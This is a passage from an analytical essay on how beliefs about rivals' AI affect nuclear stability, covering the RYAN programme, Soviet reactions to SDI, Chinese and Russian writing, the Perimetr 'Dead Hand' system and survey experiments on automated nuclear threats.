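Real systems fall between these extremes, and Geist and Lohn think a nearly effective one might be more dangerous than one that already works. They don't fully explain why, but the two calculations suggest a reason. An enemy has little reason to rush to fire its launchers if it is certain they are useless or certain they are safe. But if it thinks half of them might survive today and none next year, it has a reason to act now. Meanwhile, the system's owner may see just enough success to be tempted to use it.

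### Complacents, Alarmists and Subversionists

Geist and Lohn sorted the experts' opinions into three camps, which disagree about the technology more than about the importance of perceptions.

Complacents think the tasks that would upset the nuclear balance are too hard for AI. They would expect even the AI of 2040 to fail at them because data is scarce and real launchers are hard to tell from decoys. They also think judging when to escalate is such a broad problem that a computer would have to be better than people generally to be better at it. Geist and Lohn warn that this camp may have been underrepresented at the workshops, because the AI specialists there were probably more interested in AI safety than most in their field.

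Alarmists think AI will make existing forces vulnerable or otherwise upset the balance, and some would not trust an algorithm with any part of a nuclear decision. Several participants were uneasy because they had seen poor results from earlier attempts to write such algorithms. Alarmists also argue that software can do harm just by seeming effective, because a rival that believes it works could strike first or expand its arsenal.

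Subversionists focus on an enemy's ability to trick AI, whether by hacking it, corrupting its training data or manipulating its inputs. They can conclude that this makes an attack either less or more likely. A country that can reliably hide its launchers from AI can relax, but one that thinks it can blind an enemy's warning system may be tempted to attack.

The physical limits on tracking launchers support the Complacents on one important point, since better recognition cannot keep a satellite overhead or speed up a warhead. But even if Complacents are right about everything technical, they could still be wrong to expect little effect, because the balance would stay as it is only if Russian and Chinese leaders were also Complacents about American AI. Militaries have also started to use AI to analyse intelligence and suggest decisions without waiting for it to outperform people at everything.

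### Periods of hype and periods of distrust

The mistakes people make about AI may depend on how long they have used it. Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania who worked on emerging technology at the Pentagon from 2022 to 2024, describes three periods in the life of a technology.

People who think the technology works better than it does are prone to automation bias. For example, American Patriot missile crews fired on friendly aircraft in 2003 because they had false confidence in the system's ability to tell friend from foe.

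In the second case, the technology has improved but people trust it less than they should. At the start of the American Civil War, breech-loading and repeating rifles were already mature, but leading Union generals preferred the muzzle-loaders they knew. Warning centre staff with the same attitude might ignore software that could have exposed a false alarm.

In the third, experience brings expectations into line with performance. Horowitz calls this calibration.

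He considers the period of hype the most dangerous for strategic stability. The biggest risk would be that enthusiasm leads a military to deploy an algorithm that still has serious safety and reliability problems. Participants in the RAND workshops similarly agreed that the riskiest time would come just after AI enabled a new capability.

Horowitz calls the model notional and notes that some products, such as DVD players, improved steadily without a burst of hype. An accident can also make a military distrust a technology again. A little too much distrust may be useful in missile warning, where it guards against automation bias. Horowitz says it is too early to assess the use of AI in the nuclear domain empirically.

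His three periods mostly concern the people using a technology, whereas Geist and Lohn's claim concerns their adversaries. The two groups may go through the periods at different times. American officers might lose faith in a program for finding missile launchers after it fails a series of secret tests, while Chinese analysts remain impressed because they have seen only the contractor's advertisements.

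Horowitz's main prediction is that states confident in their second strike will take fewer risks with AI in their own nuclear forces. States that feel vulnerable, such as North Korea or perhaps Pakistan, might find automation more tempting. If so, exaggerated fear of a rival's AI could lead a state to automate parts of its own warning or launch system. An American program to find launchers could then cause an accident in another country even if it found none.

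### Would evidence correct the mistakes?

One objection, based on Horowitz's idea of calibration, is that rivals should eventually notice if a system doesn't work. This is often true of weapons that armies use in public. After the war with Iran, for example, foreign governments could see that many mobile launchers had survived weeks of American and Israeli strikes.

But people change their beliefs only when they see something they would not have expected otherwise. If a secret tracking program leaves launchers alone in peacetime whether or not it works, China learns nothing about the program from another quiet year. An attempted first strike would be the most informative test, but nobody can run one as an experiment.

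Using a capability in a non-nuclear conflict can also increase fear of what it could do in a nuclear one. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* says that Russian cyberattacks on Estonia, Georgia and Ukraine raised concerns about the security of nuclear command systems, although none of those countries had nuclear weapons. A successful conventional campaign that relied on AI could have a similar effect, because foreign planners would have to guess how much of the success would carry over to a nuclear attack.

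A false belief can have lasting effects even after it is corrected. Software changes much faster than nuclear forces do, so a state that builds silos in response to a rival's AI may still have them decades after learning that the AI was useless. Rivals could also misjudge each new version of the software. Still, misperception is unlikely to last forever, and it should be worst for new and secret systems.

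### What AI adds to an old problem

States planned for the worst long before machine learning. Schelling's analysis is from 1958, and Cold War governments worried about bombers, missile accuracy and missile defence. Geist and Lohn accept that the problem is not unique to AI, but consider it more acute with AI because the technology is advancing quickly and could affect nuclear strategy in so many ways.

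Beliefs about a capability also matter because software is hard to observe. Doubling a missile force takes years of visible construction, but Winter-Levy warned that a rival might not notice if a country suddenly got better at analysing the intelligence it already collects.

This difference is easy to overstate, because a disarming attack would still need weapons, sensors and communications that others could see. Some workshop participants thought states could use arms control to monitor or limit the sensor platforms that the AI depends on, although the AI itself might be difficult to control. For example, a limit on radar satellites would reduce the greatest threat that a rival could reasonably fear, whatever the rival believed about the software.

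### Revealing or concealing a capability

Green and Long's work shows that governments face a choice between revealing a military system to frighten a rival and keeping it secret to preserve their advantage, because a rival might not be alarmed by a system it doesn't know about.

The film *Dr. Strangelove* illustrates the problem with keeping a deterrent secret. In it, the Soviet Union builds a machine to guarantee retaliation but fails to tell anyone. A weapon cannot deter an enemy who doesn't know about it. If its owner only claims to have it, the enemy may not believe the claim, but if the owner demonstrates it, the enemy can work out how to defeat it.

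Green and Long suggest asking whether the capability is unique and how easily the enemy could counter it. At one extreme is CANOPY WING, an American programme of the early 1980s to interfere with Soviet command systems, known from East German intelligence sources. The Soviet Union could probably have fixed the weaknesses fairly easily, so the United States had good reason to keep the programme secret. At the other extreme are the intercepted radio messages that the Reagan administration released in 1983, after Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner. The messages exposed Soviet lies about the incident, and the ability to intercept such messages was useful but hardly unique. Changing the Soviet air defence force's procedures would also have been expensive, and its bureaucracy was likely to resist.

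In a later article, *Conceal or Reveal?*, Green and Long conclude that states are more likely to signal a secret capability if they might be able to duplicate it and doubt that the adversary can respond. An adversary could respond to software for finding launchers by having crews change their routes or cover their vehicles, so the software's owner has a strong reason to hide how it works.

A state can also take a middle course by revealing what a system can do while misleading the enemy about how it works. In the 1980s, the United States apparently let the Soviet Union learn that stealth aircraft were real while feeding it false technical information about them. A 1988 CIA assessment found no evidence of a Soviet system that could counter stealth. Mahnken's *Selective Disclosure* also uses the F-117 and B-2 stealth aircraft to examine how governments reveal new capabilities for strategic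 advantage.

A government could make its AI seem much better than it is by publishing a few impressive images of launchers the software had found and leaving out the thousands of misses. A rival would know that governments do this but could not tell how much to discount the claim.

Secrecy does not solve the problem either, because it usually hides how good a system is but not that it exists. Rivals can still see contracts, budgets and satellite launches, which give them plenty to worry about. In 2016, Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defence, announced that the Pentagon would reveal some capabilities for deterrence and "conceal for war-fighting advantage". He added that the budget contained many things officials did not discuss. This would have told a Chinese planner nothing about any particular system, but it officially confirmed that there was more to fear than the public could see.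 Partial secrecy may therefore alarm rivals more than full disclosure would, although a completely secret capability would alarm nobody.

A government that wanted to calm its rival would struggle to prove that its software was weak. It could invite foreign experts to watch a failed test, but they would suspect that a better version existed. Revealing the software might also help the rival hide its launchers. Better-hidden launchers could be stabilising, but military planners would be reluctant to give up the advantage.

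Openness may be easier with software that advises leaders on escalation. Geist and Lohn describe a "highly optimistic" possibility in which a state shares such an algorithm with its adversary, so that both know how it would react. They argue that designers should make it secure even if an enemy obtains a copy, because it would be dangerous to assume that none ever will. The adversary might still use its copy to find out how far it could go without triggering a recommendation to retaliate, or to look for ways to trick the algorithm.

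### Uncertainty on the attacker's side

Doubt about AI can also prevent a war. Like Lalwani, Horowitz expects this doubt to restrain an attacker, who would probably hesitate because so much could go wrong in a strike on mobile launchers.

This is a strong objection to the idea that unproven AI will lead to a deliberate first strike. Suppose both sides put the chance that an attack would succeed at 50 per cent. By the earlier calculation, the attacker would need a prize worth 120, more than the 100 it would lose if the attack failed, so it would almost certainly hold back. But the same estimate can still alarm the defender, because a much lower chance is enough to justify building warheads or raising its alert.

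A calm defender might reason that the attacker also has doubts and is unlikely to strike. If the defender then lowered its estimate of the chance of attack from 70 to 5 per cent, raising the alert would no longer be worthwhile, and uncertainty would have discouraged both sides from acting.

But this works only if the defender is confident that the attacker doubts its own software. The attacker's officials may believe their own exaggerated claims about it. If they publicly admitted that it was unreliable, that would prove little, because they would have reason to say the same thing before a surprise attack.

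## What nuclear rivals have believed about each other's computers and AI

In the 1980s, Soviet officials twice had to judge an American threat that they could not observe directly. The KGB tried to use a computer to work out whether the United States was preparing a surprise attack, and Soviet leaders had to respond to plans for an American missile shield that did not exist and might never work. Historians have enough documents on both cases to compare what officials believed with what they did. The evidence of what nuclear rivals believe about each other's AI is much thinner, and consists mainly of academic articles, public remarks and new weapons whose purpose is open to argument.

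### The KGB's search for signs of attack

In May 1981, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev and the head of the KGB, Yuri Andropov, told a KGB conference that the United States was "actively preparing for nuclear war". They used this claim to justify RYAN, a secret programme named after the Russian initials for "nuclear missile attack". *Forecasting Nuclear War*, by Schaefer, Jones and Fischer, traces the programme through the files of the Stasi, the East German security service that worked with the KGB.

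KGB officers abroad looked for signs that Western governments were preparing for war. The instructions sent to London in February 1983 set 20 tasks, such as finding out how much blood the blood banks held. By 1986, the programme's catalogue listed 292 indicators, including activity in the White House car park and the handling of important documents at the US National Archives.

Most of these signs can have innocent causes. Suppose each had a 5 per cent chance of appearing in a normal month. About 15 of the 292 would then appear in an average month even if nobody was planning an attack. The KGB's reporting system made this worse. According to Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who was spying for Britain, officers had to report alarming information even when they did not believe it. Their reports alarmed headquarters, which then asked for more.

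The KGB also had a computer model that scored Soviet power as a percentage of American power, reportedly using 40,000 weighted items of data. Its analysts assumed that the United States might attack if the American lead became decisive. They considered a score of 60 safe and anything below 40 dangerous, and by 1984 the score had reportedly fallen to 45. The model's precision was misleading, because the analysts reportedly chose the data according to what they thought had decided the Second World War, and they had no past nuclear attacks against which to check the threshold of 40.

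The KGB was partly right about what American forces could do. US analysts later ran similar simulations and estimated that after a surprise attack, Soviet forces could have delivered only about a quarter of the warheads their plans required. But the KGB was wrong to think the United States was preparing to attack.

Historians disagree about how frightened Soviet leaders were. Fischer (1997) concluded that the fears were probably genuine, although some observers had dismissed them as disinformation. Soviet documents published by the National Security Archive (2018) show that worry about war reached the Politburo (the top Soviet leadership) and the General Staff in autumn 1983.

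Many accounts go further and say that the Soviet Union nearly struck first that November, during Able Archer 83, a NATO exercise that rehearsed the move from conventional to nuclear war. Miles argues in *The War Scare That Wasn't*, using Warsaw Pact archives, that it did not. A month before the exercise, the KGB's head of foreign intelligence told the Stasi that officials had not yet made the central decisions about RYAN. East German and Czechoslovak intelligence recognised Able Archer as an exercise. Soviet officers also monitored the hourly test signal on NATO's nuclear command network and thought they would recognise a real order. When the Politburo next met, on 15 November, it discussed only domestic matters.

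Miles's evidence about the exercise is strong, because much of it comes from reports that officials wrote at the time. His evidence of what the KGB's leaders thought is weaker, since their archives remain closed and many of the former officials he cites spoke years later. The two views also conflict less than they seem to, because Soviet leaders could fear that war was coming without believing that NATO was about to start one that week.

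Fear of an attack mostly led the Soviet Union to watch more closely for signs of one. The KGB created 300 posts for RYAN, and a new division of 50 officers coordinated the work. Between 1980 and about 1985, the Soviet navy also cut the time that submarines on duty needed to launch their missiles, from four hours to 20 minutes, though it could have done this because it feared accurate American missiles, regardless of RYAN. These are the limited responses one would expect from leaders who think an attack is possible but unlikely.

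RYAN is only a partial test of Geist and Lohn's claim, because the computer belonged to the Soviet Union, not its rival. The programme added to fear of an enemy, but distrust of the programme also limited that fear. Miles notes that Markus Wolf, who ran East German foreign intelligence, called it a "burdensome waste of time". Schaefer and colleagues report that in August 1984 a deputy head of KGB foreign intelligence worried that faulty indicators might mislead the analysts. Modern AI would probably analyse such indicators much better than the KGB's computers did, so officials might be slower to doubt it.

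### A missile shield that never existed

On 23 March 1983, President Reagan announced a research programme to develop defences against ballistic missiles. The programme, officially the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) but popularly called Star Wars, never produced the shield he described. In *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?*, Podvig reconstructs the Soviet response from the papers of Vitalii Kataev, who advised the Communist Party's secretary for the defence industry.

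Soviet leaders immediately accused the United States of trying to take away their ability to retaliate. Even an imperfect missile defense might stop the few Soviet missiles that survived an American first strike. Soviet scientists were less impressed by the technology, and a commission under the physicist Evgeny Velikhov concluded that even prototypes of the laser and particle-beam weapons were unlikely before about 2000.

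In July 1985, the Soviet leadership nevertheless approved two large research programmes, one for ground-based missile defences and one for space-based defences and anti-satellite weapons. They were meant to have the technology ready by 1995 in case the country needed it. Podvig finds that the defence industry drove this decision and that most of the projects already existed. For example, engineers had started work on Skif, a laser-armed satellite, in 1976. After the decision they rushed to launch a mock-up, which failed to reach orbit in May 1987 because of a software error.

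By then, Soviet leaders were losing interest in copying the American plan. In October 1986, the Politburo asked for ways to defeat the shield instead. Engineers proposed missiles that burned for a shorter time, missiles that rotated so a laser could not heat one spot, and warheads that glided through the atmosphere. One design gave a heavy missile eight separate second stages, so the defence would face eight targets early in the flight instead of one. Most of these ideas used proven technology and were fairly cheap. Podvig argues that these ideas gave Soviet leaders the confidence to pursue arms reductions, and in 1987 Moscow effectively dropped its objections to SDI in the negotiations.

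This history supports the claim that a system can change a rival's behaviour even if it doesn't work. SDI complicated arms control for several years and encouraged the Soviet Union to develop better missiles and anti-satellite weapons. But Soviet alarm faded within about four years, once experts had studied the technology and found ways to counter it. The reaction was also fairly cheap, and Podvig finds no evidence for the popular view that SDI added substantially to the burden on the Soviet economy.

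The 1985 decision also complicates the claim, because the Soviet Union responded to SDI even though its experts thought the technology was probably many years away. The Soviet defence industry could benefit from fear of the American shield without believing it would work. If American AI causes similar fear, a contractor in Moscow or Beijing could use that fear to win money for a project the government would otherwise have refused, even if the country's best engineers doubted the software.

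### What Chinese and Russian writers say about American AI

Chen Qi and Zhu Rongsheng of Tsinghua University in Beijing gave the most direct Chinese statement of the fear. According to Saalman, they wrote in August 2018 that AI had made China and Russia more worried about American technology for tracking mobile launchers. They argued that AI could upset the balance between major powers just by making retaliation less credible, which would put more pressure on decision makers to strike first. They also said an arms race might push countries to deploy unsafe AI. Their suggested remedies included attacking the enemy's sensors and using AI to deceive them.

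This closely matches what Geist and Lohn wrote in the same year, including the remedies. Saalman notes that Western writing informs Chinese academic work on the subject, so Chen and Zhu may have been partly repeating what American analysts said China feared. American analysts could then cite them as proof, even though no one had shown that Chinese commanders or Party leaders held the view.

Chinese academics also see benefits. Chen and Zhu suggested that better reconnaissance could give leaders more credible information when they do not trust each other. In 2022, Zhang Dongdong of Dalian Maritime University argued that AI could make early warning more reliable and arms-control agreements easier to enforce. Lu Chuanying, an expert on cyberspace governance, warned in 2025 that opaque AI in any country's nuclear control systems could make people doubt those systems in an emergency, which is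 a different concern from American AI finding Chinese launchers.

Other Chinese researchers, including some at the National University of Defence Technology's school of electronic countermeasures, study American military AI in more technical detail. Their work shows close attention to American progress, though not necessarily alarm. Saalman points out that this attention could lead China either to counter American systems or to build similar ones.

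The Russian evidence is less specific. Geist and Lohn reported that Russian military analysts had debated their country's vulnerability in the military press for years, and tended to assume that current and future American capabilities were a dire threat. Geist and Lohn concluded that Russia and China "appear to believe" that the United States is trying to use AI against their nuclear forces. The evidence they describe is good support for a general Russian fear of American technology, but much weaker support for a fear of AI in particular.

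President Putin's best-known remark about AI is that whoever leads in it "will be the ruler of the world". *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations* (McDonnell, Chesnut et al., 2023) quotes it alongside a call by President Xi for China to be at the forefront of AI research. The remarks show that both leaders think AI matters, but not what they think American software can do.

### What Americans expect of Russian and Chinese AI

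In a study for the US State Department's arms control bureau, McDonnell and colleagues thought Russia and China would probably explore nuclear uses of AI, because both were seeking an advantage in AI while modernising their nuclear forces. This inference is reasonable, but it is not evidence that either country has a working system.

To explore the danger, they listed hypothetical AI-equipped nuclear forces for the United States, Russia and China in about 2035. They then held two workshops where experts discussed how these forces could interact in a crisis. They also considered it a nuclear risk in itself that AI's effect on the military balance is hard to judge, since leaders base decisions on that judgement. This supports Geist and Lohn's reasoning, although it too rests on expert opinion.

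American officials have said little in public about particular Russian or Chinese nuclear AI systems. Admiral Correll's remarks about AI as a threat are too general to show what he thinks rivals can do. Johnson, an outside analyst, suggests that China might find automation attractive because it would keep control of nuclear weapons with a few trusted people. He notes that there is no sign that Beijing has given lower-level commanders authority to launch if an attack kills the leadership.

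### Poseidon and Sarmat

Geist and Lohn treat two Russian weapons as signs that fear of American technology is already changing nuclear forces. The first is Poseidon, which they call Status-6, a nuclear-powered underwater drone with a range of up to 10,000 kilometres. Russian television briefly showed a supposedly secret slide of it in November 2015. Because communicating under water is hard, the drone would have to find its own way past American defences. Geist and Lohn think that recent progress in AI made this possible. Russia was therefore using AI to respond to American technology, but it did not necessarily fear American AI.

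Missile defence explains the design better, since interceptors cannot stop a weapon that arrives under the sea. The timing also fits better, because the slide appeared more than a year before the Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017. When Putin publicly presented Poseidon and the Sarmat missile in March 2018, he blamed American missile defences and the US withdrawal from the treaty that had limited them. Prestige may have mattered too. Most Western observers concluded that the television leak was deliberate, so Moscow apparently wanted people to see the weapon.

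Sarmat has a closer connection to AI. Russia once planned to give up large silo-based missiles with multiple warheads. Geist and Lohn think it changed its mind because it feared its mobile launchers were vulnerable, and that it now intends to launch during an attack instead of riding it out. Better software for finding mobile launchers would produce this fear.

But Russia has not acted as if its mobile launchers could no longer survive, since most of its ICBMs are still mobile. Sarmat can approach over the southern hemisphere, which would help it avoid American radars and interceptors but would not hide a launcher. It also replaces an ageing Soviet missile, and without a replacement Russia would have had to give up that type of weapon.

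The plan to protect Sarmat's silos is older still. Geist and Lohn describe a system called Mozyr, which would make incoming warheads explode slightly too far away to destroy the silo. Podvig's documents show that Soviet engineers were working on a system of that name in the late 1980s and expected to deploy it by 1991. The idea began as a response to American missiles, though Russia may have revived it because of new fears.

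### China's silos and faster launch

China's new silos are consistent with a fear of AI in one respect. If Chinese leaders thought the United States would soon be able to track their mobile launchers, they would have good reason to put more missiles somewhere else. About three years before outside analysts spotted China's new silo fields in satellite images, Chen and Zhu gave stronger silos as an example of how a country could preserve its ability to retaliate in an age of AI.

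China could also have built the silos for reasons unrelated to AI. An attacker would have to use warheads on them even if many of the silos were empty. Aiming two warheads at each of China's roughly 343 silos would take 686 warheads, or about 44 per cent of the 1,550 that the New START treaty allowed the United States to deploy. A larger missile force would also leave more missiles to get through American defences, and Chinese leaders may think that a great power should have a larger force.

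China has greatly expanded its force of mobile missiles, which it probably would not have done if it were sure that AI could find them. But worry about AI might still have led it to buy more, because the software would then have more launchers to find.

The move towards launching on warning raises the same problem. In its November 2025 white paper on arms control, China said it was building up its early warning, command and control, "missile penetration" and "rapid response". Missile penetration means getting past an enemy's defences, which suggests concern about American interceptors. Early warning and rapid response would protect silo-based missiles from any accurate attack, whether or not the attack relied on AI.

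Saalman cites an outside assessment that China is developing radars to detect stealth aircraft and low-flying cruise missiles. These radars suggest that China also worries about a conventional attack on its nuclear forces or their command system. AI could make such an attack more effective by finding targets, but stealth aircraft and cruise missiles threatened China long before modern machine learning.

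The evidence is therefore consistent with AI being one of several reasons. It is a more plausible reason for China than for Russia, because China's expansion came later, after image recognition had improved greatly. But no public evidence shows that AI was necessary to China's decision to build the silos.

### Reactions to Golden Dome

In a joint statement in May 2025, Russia and China called President Trump's Golden Dome missile defence plan deeply destabilising. The plan is a poor test of how they react to AI because it combines several threats. Trump's order called for space-based interceptors and for ways to destroy missiles before launch. The second aim would require finding launchers, the task AI could help with most. Russia and China could object to both aims without having any view about AI.

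The history of SDI is a reason not to infer too much from early condemnation of Golden Dome. Soviet leaders denounced Reagan's plan at once, but Podvig finds that their internal estimates did not specifically cover its effects until about 1985. Russian and Chinese engineers may likewise still be working out how well the new system would perform.

Weapons that Russia or China present as new answers to Golden Dome may be old projects. In 1987, Soviet planners added a gliding warhead to their programme for defeating SDI, and they tested it twice in 1990. After another test in 2004, Russia presented the same vehicle as a response to the American missile defences of the time.

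Russia and China may take Golden Dome more seriously than Soviet experts took SDI, because companies can already build and launch thousands of satellites. But if Russia and China follow the Soviet example, they will look for cheap ways to defeat it, such as missiles whose engines burn for a shorter time.

### Telling fear of AI from fear of American power

The timing, design and official justification of Kontakt, a Soviet anti-satellite missile, all indicate that it was a response to a particular American weapon. In November 1984, the United States carried out its second test of an anti-satellite missile launched from a fighter aircraft. Two weeks later, the Soviet government approved Kontakt for its own MiG-31 fighter. According to Podvig, the Soviet defence industry justified the project by arguing that it had to develop systems like those of the United States.

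The same kinds of evidence could help to separate a response to AI from a response to American power in general.

| Evidence | More likely if the fear is of AI | More likely if the fear is of American power in general |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | The change follows a demonstration of new software | The change follows new missiles, interceptors or the end of a treaty |
| Design | Launchers get covers or decoys designed to fool image-recognition software | The state builds more warheads, silos and missiles that can evade defences |
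| Operations | Crews break up patterns that software could learn | All nuclear forces go on higher alert |
| Who responds | Mainly states that depend on mobile launchers | Also states whose weapons are mostly at sea or in silos |
| Internal documents | Officials cite AI when they ask for money or new orders | Officials cite missile defence or accurate conventional weapons |

Evidence helps to decide between two explanations only to the extent that it is more likely under one than the other. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a state would have an 80 per cent chance of building silos if it feared AI, and a 70 per cent chance if it feared only American power in general. If both explanations seemed equally likely beforehand, seeing silos would raise the chance that AI was the reason from 50 to just 53 per cent. Now suppose the state would have a 50 per cent chance of issuing covers designed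 to fool software if it feared AI, and a 10 per cent chance if it did not. Seeing the covers would raise the chance that it feared AI from 50 to 83 per cent. A small change in how crews hide their launchers could therefore be more informative about a state's fear of AI than hundreds of new silos.

Even this evidence could mislead, because a cover that fools software might also fool a human analyst or a radar. Chinese planners may also never have considered AI separately from the US satellites and missiles that would make use of it, because AI would be far less threatening to China without them.

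Internal documents would settle the question best, as the Kataev papers largely did for SDI. But historians could read those papers only after the Soviet Union collapsed.

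## Automatic retaliation and pledges of human control

A state that doubts its ability to retaliate can build silos, disperse its launchers or prepare to launch on warning. It can also arrange for its missiles to fire even if an attack kills its leaders or cuts them off from their forces. The Soviet Union built such a system in the 1980s, and Russia says it is still in service. Britain, China, France and the United States have promised to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons, but their rivals cannot inspect the software involved.

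### Why a state might automate retaliation

The best argument for automatic retaliation is that it could let leaders wait. Suppose a president receives a warning that has a 16 per cent chance of being real, as in the earlier example of two sensors that share half their errors. Suppose a real attack would have a 60 per cent chance of killing the leadership before anyone ordered retaliation. Waiting then carries about a 10 per cent chance (0.16 × 0.6) of suffering an attack without retaliating. An automatic backup that worked nine times out of ten would cut this to about 1 per cent. The president would then have much less reason to launch at once, which would carry an 84 per cent chance of starting a nuclear war over a false alarm.

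But the backup could also launch by mistake. It might be designed to launch if its sensors detect a nuclear explosion and it has lost contact with the leadership. If a false detection and a broken link each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of occurring during a crisis, and were independent, both would occur in one crisis in a million. If half the false detections came with a broken link, perhaps because one cyberattack caused both, both would occur in one crisis in 2,000.

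Two American analysts, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, argued in 2019 that the United States might need an AI-based automated response system because newer weapons leave so little time to react. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) note in *Out of the Loop* that very few scholars agree. An automated system would give an enemy another target to hack. Schwartz and Horowitz cite a series of wargames in which many players who could hack an enemy's nuclear command system did so. In one scenario, between 11 and 21 per cent of the groups with that ability launched a nuclear attack.

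### Horowitz's second-strike hypothesis

Horowitz argues that the less secure a state feels, the more tempted it is to automate retaliation. In a hypothetical case, a government that is 95 per cent sure it could retaliate can gain at most five percentage points from an automatic system, while one that is 40 per cent sure could gain up to 60. Both would risk an accident, so the more secure state has much less reason to automate.

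American behaviour fits this hypothesis. In 2016, the head of Air Force Global Strike Command, General Robin Rand, said he wanted the B-21 bomber, then in development, to have a crew on board, particularly for nuclear missions. Russia relies more on nuclear weapons because its conventional forces are weaker, and it has shown more interest in uncrewed nuclear weapons, such as the Poseidon drone. Russian sources have also speculated about an uncrewed nuclear bomber.

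China fits less well with the idea that vulnerable nuclear forces lead states to automate retaliation. Its force was small and fairly vulnerable for decades, yet there is no public evidence that it automated retaliation, and it still stores nearly all its warheads away from their launchers. A state that plans to retaliate days after an attack may not see faster retaliation as the way to make up for a vulnerable force.

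Horowitz also argues that autocrats have another reason to automate, because they often distrust their own soldiers. Software could reduce the number of people between the ruler and the weapons, and it would not refuse an order out of hidden opposition to the regime. The Soviet Union was an autocracy that also feared losing its ability to launch a second strike, so its example cannot show which reason mattered more.

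An insecure state has alternatives to automating retaliation. It can delegate launch authority to its officers, as American presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan did in various circumstances, or it can plan to strike first. In a November 2018 interview, translated in russiandefpolicy's *"Dead Hand" Alive and Modernized?*, General Viktor Yesin, a former chief of staff of Russia's missile forces, said that Russia would have "no choice" but to move from retaliation to pre-emption if American missiles arrived in Europe. A rival that makes Russia feel less secure might therefore face a policy of pre-emption, which would be worse than an automatic system.

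### The Soviet Perimetr system

Perimetr, known in the West as the Dead Hand, is a backup for the normal Russian command system. Russian officials have said little about it. Ryabikhin (2019) reports in *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems* that the defence ministry says the missile forces introduced it in 1986 and describes it as an automated complex for managing a massive retaliatory strike. The commander of those forces, General Sergei Karakayev, confirmed in 2011 that it was still on duty. Ryabikhin, a Russian researcher who served in the Soviet air force, regards most other claims about it as rumour.

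The most detailed account comes from Valery Yarynich, who helped to develop the system. He described it as working in four steps:

1. A senior official switches it on during a crisis.
2. It monitors seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil.
3. If it finds them, it checks whether the link to the General Staff still works. If the link is live and no more signs of attack appear for a set time, probably between 15 minutes and an hour, it shuts down.
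4. If the link is dead, it passes launch authority to the officers on duty in a protected bunker.

Those officers could then fire special rockets that would fly over the country and broadcast the launch order to the surviving missiles.

Other insiders disagreed about whether the system needed the officers, and even about whether it existed. Several spoke to BDM, a Pentagon contractor, for a 1995 study of Soviet intentions. The National Security Archive made the study public in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (2009).

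| Former official | Could it launch without a human decision after the attack? | Did it enter service? |
|---|---|---|
| Varfolomei Korobushin, missile forces | Yes, once someone had activated it | Yes |
| Vitalii Kataev, Communist Party adviser | Not completely automatic, and someone had to activate it | Yes, by the early 1980s |
| Andrian Danilevich, General Staff | Planners considered an automatic trigger | No, they thought it too dangerous |
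| Viktor Surikov, missile designer | Engineers designed it to | No, Marshal Akhromeyev rejected it |

Surikov added that Akhromeyev had rejected the design on Korobushin's advice, although Korobushin said that the system existed. All these men were recalling secret work from years earlier and may not have been describing the same thing. The simplest explanation that fits most of the accounts, though not easily Korobushin's, is that Soviet planners rejected a fully automatic system and built one that left the last step to officers in a bunker. Podvig also thinks that a person has to take that step.

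Danilevich said the automatic trigger was also dropped because better early warning and missiles that were readier to launch had made it unnecessary. This is some of the best evidence for Horowitz's hypothesis, because it shows planners losing interest in automation as they grew more confident that they could retaliate.

Yarynich said that the system also protected against hasty decisions. A leader who received an uncertain warning could switch it on and wait, knowing that retaliation would follow even if he died. This would explain why Moscow kept the system secret for so long, since it could calm the leaders who knew about it without being made public.

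More recently, Russian politicians have used the Dead Hand as a threat. In the summer of 2025, former president Dmitry Medvedev alluded to it in an online quarrel with President Trump, who announced on 1 August that he had ordered two nuclear submarines to move in response.

Ryabikhin repeats an unconfirmed claim that the core of Perimetr runs on AI software. The four steps don't require AI, since an engineer could write them all as simple rules.

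### Automation as a threat

Perimetr's designers intended it to retaliate after a nuclear attack. A leader could also use automation to make a threat to use nuclear weapons first more believable. Carrying out such a threat against another nuclear power could be suicidal, so the target may assume that the leader is bluffing. Schelling compared such contests to the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window wins, provided the other driver can still turn. Handing the launch decision to a computer might make the target back down in the same way.

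Schwartz and Horowitz tested this idea in three survey experiments in Britain. Participants read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030. In the first version, President Putin warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against his forces but did not mention nuclear weapons. In the second, he threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at the first sign that NATO had done so. In the third, he made the same threat but announced that an AI system would carry it out automatically. Participants estimated how likely Russia was to use a nuclear weapon if NATO used missiles or strike aircraft anyway, and said whether they would support using them.

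The first experiment, in September 2023, involved 800 members of the public. Everyone read the vague warning and then one of the nuclear threats. The automated threat raised the perceived chance of nuclear use by about 12 percentage points more than the human one. Of those who read the automated threat, 20 per cent strongly opposed crossing Putin's line, compared with 11 per cent of those who read the human one. People also thought an accidental launch was about 13 points more likely with automation.

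Participants in this version read that a computer "rather than Putin" would make the final decision, which made the difference explicit. Schwartz and Horowitz removed that sentence for the second experiment, which had about 1,060 participants. Automation still made the threat more credible, but its effect on support for crossing the line was no longer statistically significant.

The third experiment used the milder wording on 117 members of the British parliament in October 2024. Each of them read all three versions.

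| Average answer from members of parliament | Vague warning | Nuclear threat, human decision | Nuclear threat, automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon | 34.3% | 38.5% | 39.1% |
| Opposition to crossing the line (7-point scale) | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Chance of an accidental launch | Not asked | 26.3% | 28.2% |

The politicians did not find the automated threat significantly more credible than the human one, or an accident significantly more likely. Yet support for crossing the line was about nine percentage points lower when the threat was automated, a difference of roughly ten people in a group this size. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have felt less sure of their estimates because nobody can bargain with a computer. A politician might also find it easier to justify backing down from a machine.

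The results are decent evidence that automation can make a nuclear threat somewhat more effective, but the effect on the people closest to power was small. They answered a questionnaire about an imaginary war, with no allies, advisers or voters pressing them. All three samples were British and Putin made every threat, so the results may not hold for other countries.

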